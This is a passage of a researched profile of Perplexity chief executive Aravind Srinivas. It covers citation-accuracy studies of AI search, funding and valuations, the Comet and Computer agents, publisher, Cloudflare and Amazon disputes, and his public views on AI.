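In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources cited by several AI search services supported their answers. They split the answers into single statements and used a language model to check each one against its cited sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across the systems. Perplexity's Deep Research mode, which searches repeatedly before writing a long report, did especially badly on a related measure, with 97.5 per cent of its statements unsupported by its listed sources.

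That last figure is close to total failure, which may partly reflect faults in the measurement. When two people repeated 100 of the checks by hand, their judgements correlated with the model's at only 0.62, and the researchers could not retrieve about 15 per cent of the web addresses. But moderate errors in judging would not make a reliable system appear to fail almost every time.

Human reviewers rated Perplexity more favourably. In October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed news answers from four AI assistants, and DW, one of the participants, reports that 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems. Particle.news' *AI Assistants Misstate Nearly Half of News Summaries, BBC/EBU Audit Finds* puts the share at 15 per cent for both Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, and 72 per cent for Google's Gemini. The journalists judged whole answers about the news, so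 their percentages aren't directly comparable with those in *DeepTRACE*.

Other AI search tools have the same weakness. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an automated checker on Google's AI Overviews for medical questions and found that the cited pages supported 47.1 per cent of 12,175 statements. A study cited in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, had a much better result, finding insufficient support for about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims. The results vary too widely for a single error rate to describe AI search, but all of these studies found enough unsupported claims to justify opening the source before relying on anything important.

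Srinivas addressed such criticism generally in 2024, before any of these studies appeared, saying that hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) would become rarer as models and indexes improved. He said he had rejected suggestions to keep ordinary search links prominent in case an answer was wrong, because he was betting on that improvement.

### Investors and money to the end of 2023

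Perplexity started by renting its language models from OpenAI, and potential investors worried that it was only a "wrapper" around another company's technology. Srinivas replied that users want a good answer quickly and don't care whose model produced it. He criticised start-ups that raised $50 million or more and committed most of it to training, only to match a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Yarats argued that renting a model let the company find out whether anyone wanted the product before paying to train one, and that the users it attracted then supplied data for training smaller, cheaper models. The argument was sound for a company with little money, but renting left Perplexity dependent on suppliers that could become competitors.

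According to Huxiu, Perplexity raised a $3.1 million seed round in September 2022, before it had a public product. The early backers included Gil, Friedman, LeCun, Karpathy and Jeff Dean of Google. Yarats recalls Dean telling the Perplexity team that Google had long wanted to build something similar, but that a great many of its users would be upset if even 1 per cent of answers were invented. A machine transcript of *The Aarthi & Sriram Show* appears to name Elon Musk as a backer too, but "Elon" is probably a mishearing of "Elad".

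On a Friday in early 2023, Srinivas agreed terms for the next funding round with the venture firm NEA and went for coffee with Yarats, where they saw leaked screenshots of a new version of Microsoft's Bing with a built-in chatbot. NEA still had 30 days to examine the company and could have withdrawn. Another investor that had made an offer extended its review to 45 days. Pete Sonsini of NEA phoned the next day to say the deal stood.

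Huxiu dates this Series A to March 2023 and puts it at $25.6 million, at a valuation of $150 million. The host of The Cognitive Revolution gave a figure of $15 million at about the same time, but press reports that April put it at about $26 million, which fits Huxiu's figure. The two rounds together came to $28.7 million. By that autumn Srinivas was claiming several million queries a day, roughly six or seven times as many as in the spring, although he estimated that ChatGPT still had about 40 times Perplexity's traffic. Perplexity raised $73.6 million in its next round, in January 2024.

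## Chief executive of Perplexity and public views on AI, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 investors valued Perplexity at $520 million. Srinivas then raised money at a higher valuation five times in twenty months, reaching $20 billion in September 2025, according to *Perplexity*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The early valuations were high relative to the company's revenue. Clark and Palazzolo, in *IVP Leads Investment in AI Search Startup Perplexity at $500 Million Valuation*, put the January 2024 valuation at about 150 times annual recurring revenue, then $3 million.

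The table lists valuations and annualised revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. The figures to the end of 2025 come from Sacra. The August 2026 figures come from anonymous sources who spoke to the technology news site The Information, and the $1 billion figure comes from Srinivas.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $520 million | $7 million |
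| December 2024 | $9 billion | $63 million |
| September 2025 | $20 billion | $232 million (end of year) |
| August 2026 | over $30 billion, in talks only | over $750 million |
| November 2026 | $20 billion (last known round) | $1 billion |

As Perplexity has grown, investors have offered less for each dollar of its revenue. Its valuation was about 143 times annualised revenue in December 2024, and the valuation under discussion in August 2026 was about 40 times.

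The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported talks on a funding round worth billions of dollars. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, already owned part of Perplexity. The Next Web's *Nvidia is in talks to back Perplexity at more than $30bn* adds that the two had also considered a technology licensing arrangement. Neither company would comment. The talks had apparently not led to a deal by October, when Pritchard (2026), in *Perplexity Valuation 2026*, still traced most of the valuations in circulation to the 2025 round. Even a completed deal would have been an imperfect measure of Perplexity's worth, because Nvidia has another reason to invest. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly eyes another investment in Perplexity AI at a $30B valuation* (2026) describes the stake as a kind of insurance against Perplexity switching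 to a rival's chips.

Perplexity's revenue has exceeded its projections. The Information reported that when the company was raising money at a $9 billion valuation, it told investors to expect annualised revenue of $127 million in 2025 and $656 million by the end of 2026. On 17 November 2026, Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a one-line item from the Chinese newswire Cailianshe, reported Srinivas as saying that the figure had just passed $1 billion. Sacra estimates the same amount for November, though its estimate may be based on his statement.

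Srinivas has also become less firm about when to list the company on the stock market. In 2025 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he wanted "at least three more years", according to it-daily, and the company aimed to be earning a profit before interest, tax and depreciation by then. He held to 2028 in June 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic filed for their own listings. He said his date didn't depend on theirs, although he expected "ripple effects" if they went badly, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). By mid-November he thought a listing was possible as early as 2027, Dobler reported in *Srinivas* (2026). The revenue figure doesn't show whether Perplexity has met its profit target.

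### From search to agents

Until 2025 Perplexity mostly answered questions. Srinivas has since moved it towards agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The first big step was Comet, a web browser released in July 2025. Its assistant can read any open tab, open new ones, fill in forms, send emails and book travel while the user does something else.

A browser also shows its maker what people do online. Google learns its users' habits through Chrome, Gmail and Android, and Kahn (2025) reports in *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google* that Perplexity saw Comet as a way to get similar information. In April 2025, Srinivas said on the TBPN podcast that data from the browser would help Perplexity show more relevant advertising. Ten months later the company gave up advertising altogether, saying it would damage users' trust in the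 answers. This removed an obvious conflict of interest but left Perplexity dependent on subscriptions and usage fees for most of its revenue.

His position on Google's browser changed much faster. Srinivas testified in the American antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, where the Justice Department wanted the judge to make Google sell Chrome. He told Kahn that Google should keep Chrome but have to make it easier to choose another browser on Android phones. Less than three weeks after Kahn's profile appeared, Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, nearly twice its own valuation at the time. The judge let Google keep Chrome that September.

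Perplexity Computer followed in February 2026. (SiliconANGLE gives April, which is probably the date of the Mac version.) A user describes the result they want, such as a market report with a spreadsheet and a covering email, and Computer divides the work among as many as 19 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. crypto.news quotes Srinivas as saying that "one reasons, another codes, another writes." With permission, Computer can also work with files and applications on the user's machine.

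An agent that works through many steps costs far more to run than a search, so Srinivas changed how the company charges. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan get 10,000 credits a month and pay for anything beyond that. Circlo reports that annualised revenue rose 50 per cent in one month, to more than $450 million in March 2026, after the company introduced Computer and the new pricing. Because usage fees vary more than subscriptions, multiplying one month's revenue by twelve is a less reliable way to estimate annual revenue than it was when nearly everyone paid a flat rate.

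In April, Srinivas called the "pivot to Computer" a "full circle" in a post quoted by Business Today (2026), because Perplexity had begun as a tool that its four-person team built for itself. The comparison is fair for the Slack bot of 2022. But the pivot also addresses a doubt about the company from 2025, when Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Kahn that Perplexity lacked the scale to compete and that its best outcome was a sale to Apple. Annualised revenue has grown about tenfold since the $100 million that Perplexity claimed in March 2025, but part of that growth came from agents, so it doesn't settle whether Singh was wrong about search.

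### Borrowed models

Srinivas had rented models both to save money and because he believed they would become commodities and companies would have to compete on what they built on top. He recalled thinking, "Don't be the yet-another-model company". By June 2026 he was arguing that the model was no longer the product.

Computer is good evidence for Srinivas's view. Perplexity roughly quadrupled its revenue in under a year by combining models that other companies also sell, so customers were evidently paying for something besides the models. Because the work is spread across suppliers, Perplexity can also send part of a job to another supplier if one raises its prices or falls behind.

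Perplexity still depends on its suppliers as a group. In January 2026 it signed a three-year, $750 million agreement with Microsoft, whose cloud service gives it access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. That averages $250 million a year, slightly more than Perplexity's annualised revenue when it signed. Several of these suppliers sell competing products, and a company that makes both the model and the agent doesn't have to pay a competitor's margin. OpenAI released its own agent in the same month as Comet, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity CEO Cheers OpenAI/Anthropic Listings, Plans 2028 IPO* mentions OpenAI's plan to combine agents, coding tools and outside services in ChatGPT.

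That June, Srinivas said OpenAI and Anthropic deserved their steep valuations because "they are on the frontier", and that six months without an advance from either would be "a problem for them". This is compatible with his view of his own business, since a company can do well selling what others make. But it counts against the stronger claim that models have become interchangeable, because buyers wouldn't pay extra for frontier models if that were true.

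### Publishers and Amazon

Perplexity also depends on the people who write the pages it searches. Publishers object that readers who get the substance of an article from Perplexity have little reason to visit the publisher's site, where it earns money from advertising and subscriptions. Some also accuse the company of ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website asks automated programs not to visit. Following it is voluntary, but Perplexity had said it would.

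Forbes threatened legal action in 2024, alleging that Perplexity had copied its reporting without adequate credit. Srinivas conceded that the feature involved had "rough edges" and agreed that sources should be easier to find. Discussing robots.txt with the magazine Fast Company, he said that Perplexity also relied on other companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Even if those crawlers collected the pages, Perplexity chose the suppliers and used the results.

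Srinivas's broader defence is that Perplexity has been more honest than Google. He told Kahn that the company had been "very transparent" with publishers that answer engines would send them fewer visitors. Figures from Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of internet traffic, support the prediction. Google used to collect publishers' pages twice for every visitor it sent them, and by 2025 the ratio was 18 to one. It was 1,500 to one for OpenAI and 60,000 to one for Anthropic. Kahn gives no ratio for Perplexity. Publishers complain that they are not compensated for the lost traffic, and Perplexity's openness does not change that.

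The company responded by sharing revenue with publishers. Under a programme it began in 2024, partners received part of the income from sponsored questions shown beneath answers that drew on their work. Partners included Time, Der Spiegel, Le Monde, the Los Angeles Times and Fortune, the magazine that published Kahn's profile. In August 2025 Perplexity added Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. It promised publishers 80 per cent of the proceeds and set aside an initial $42.5 million. Comet Plus mattered more once Perplexity dropped advertising, which the earlier programme had depended on.

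That same month Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new websites that no search engine listed, told all crawlers to stay out, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about the sites' contents. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it differs from crawling the web in bulk.

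The publisher Dow Jones and the *New York Post*, both owned by News Corp, sued Perplexity in October 2024. They allege that it infringed their copyrights, and that it diluted their trademarks by attributing false statements to their publications. Perplexity called the allegations "misleading at best". In August 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but did not decide which side was right. *The New York Times* filed its own copyright suit that December.

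Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them without disclosing that a program was at work. Amazon argues that agents must identify themselves and follow a site's rules. Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it. A judge issued a preliminary injunction keeping Comet's agent off Amazon, but an appeals court paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal. Sacra's account does not cover the outcome of that appeal.

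The Amazon and Cloudflare disputes raise much the same question of whether a program acting on one person's request should be treated like that person. A human shopper doesn't have to say which browser they use. But websites can handle people more easily than software that makes thousands of requests, and ads and online shops are designed for people looking at the page. Perplexity needs its position to win because an agent would be much less useful if any website could block it.

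### Views on AI

In June 2024 Srinivas said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he worried less about who could obtain a powerful model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, than about who could afford to run it. He imagined a system that would research a hard question for a long time and produce an excellent answer. If each run were extremely expensive, the few people who could afford it would gain a great deal of power. Perplexity's Computer, which completes long tasks for subscribers paying $200 a month, suggests that ordinary versions of such work became affordable fairly quickly. But Srinivas was concerned about the hardest questions, and the price of a monthly plan is weak evidence of what answering those will cost.

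He also told Fridman that AI had not yet acquired natural curiosity. It could investigate a question, he said, but people still had to choose one worth asking, so more capable AI would make human curiosity more valuable. Whether or not it is true, this view suits the business of a company that answers questions. He made a related point at the Oxford Union in June 2025, where he urged students not to let tradition confine them and said that conventional wisdom had often been wrong.

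Srinivas supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Perplexity has deployed and modified one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. According to Kahn, Perplexity was the first company to deploy it and show users its reasoning. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, so in February Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence.

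Perplexity had specialists list about 300 censored topics, then trained the model further on roughly 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. In one example the company published, the original R1 answered a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price with official Chinese positions, while the new version analysed the risk. Perplexity reported that, on its own tests, the retraining had not harmed the model's reasoning. The release shows why open weights appealed to Srinivas, because no customer could have altered a model so thoroughly through a supplier's service. Open weights also give Perplexity an alternative to suppliers that compete with it.

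DeepSeek also influenced Srinivas's comments on export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Srinivas told CNBC in January 2025 that "necessity is the mother of invention," arguing that the shortage had pushed DeepSeek to find workarounds that made its model more efficient. His argument concerns a side effect of the controls and leaves open whether DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips.

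Srinivas told The Verge's Decoder podcast in July 2025 that Comet would be able to do a week of a recruiter's work from a single instruction, and he expected it to take over much of what executive assistants do. In April 2026 he instead emphasised business growth, writing that founders were using Computer "to grow companies that matter to the economy and their communities", and that Perplexity had increased its revenue fivefold with only 34 per cent more staff. The two statements are compatible, because founders can benefit from growing a company without hiring a recruiter even though recruiters lose work.

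When Srinivas talks about trust in AI, he usually means factual accuracy. He told Kahn that for OpenAI "hallucination is a feature", since ChatGPT also has to write poems and invent ideas, whereas for Perplexity it "is a bug". Later that year, Venkit and colleagues found many unsupported statements in Perplexity's Deep Research reports, so the distinction describes the company's aim better than its performance. At a University of Chicago event in 2025, Srinivas also called chatbots that imitate a romantic partner dangerous, because people could come to prefer them to real life and become easy to manipulate. He said Perplexity would not build one. In these remarks he does not address misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers never intended, even though his company now sells an agent that can act on a customer's files and accounts.
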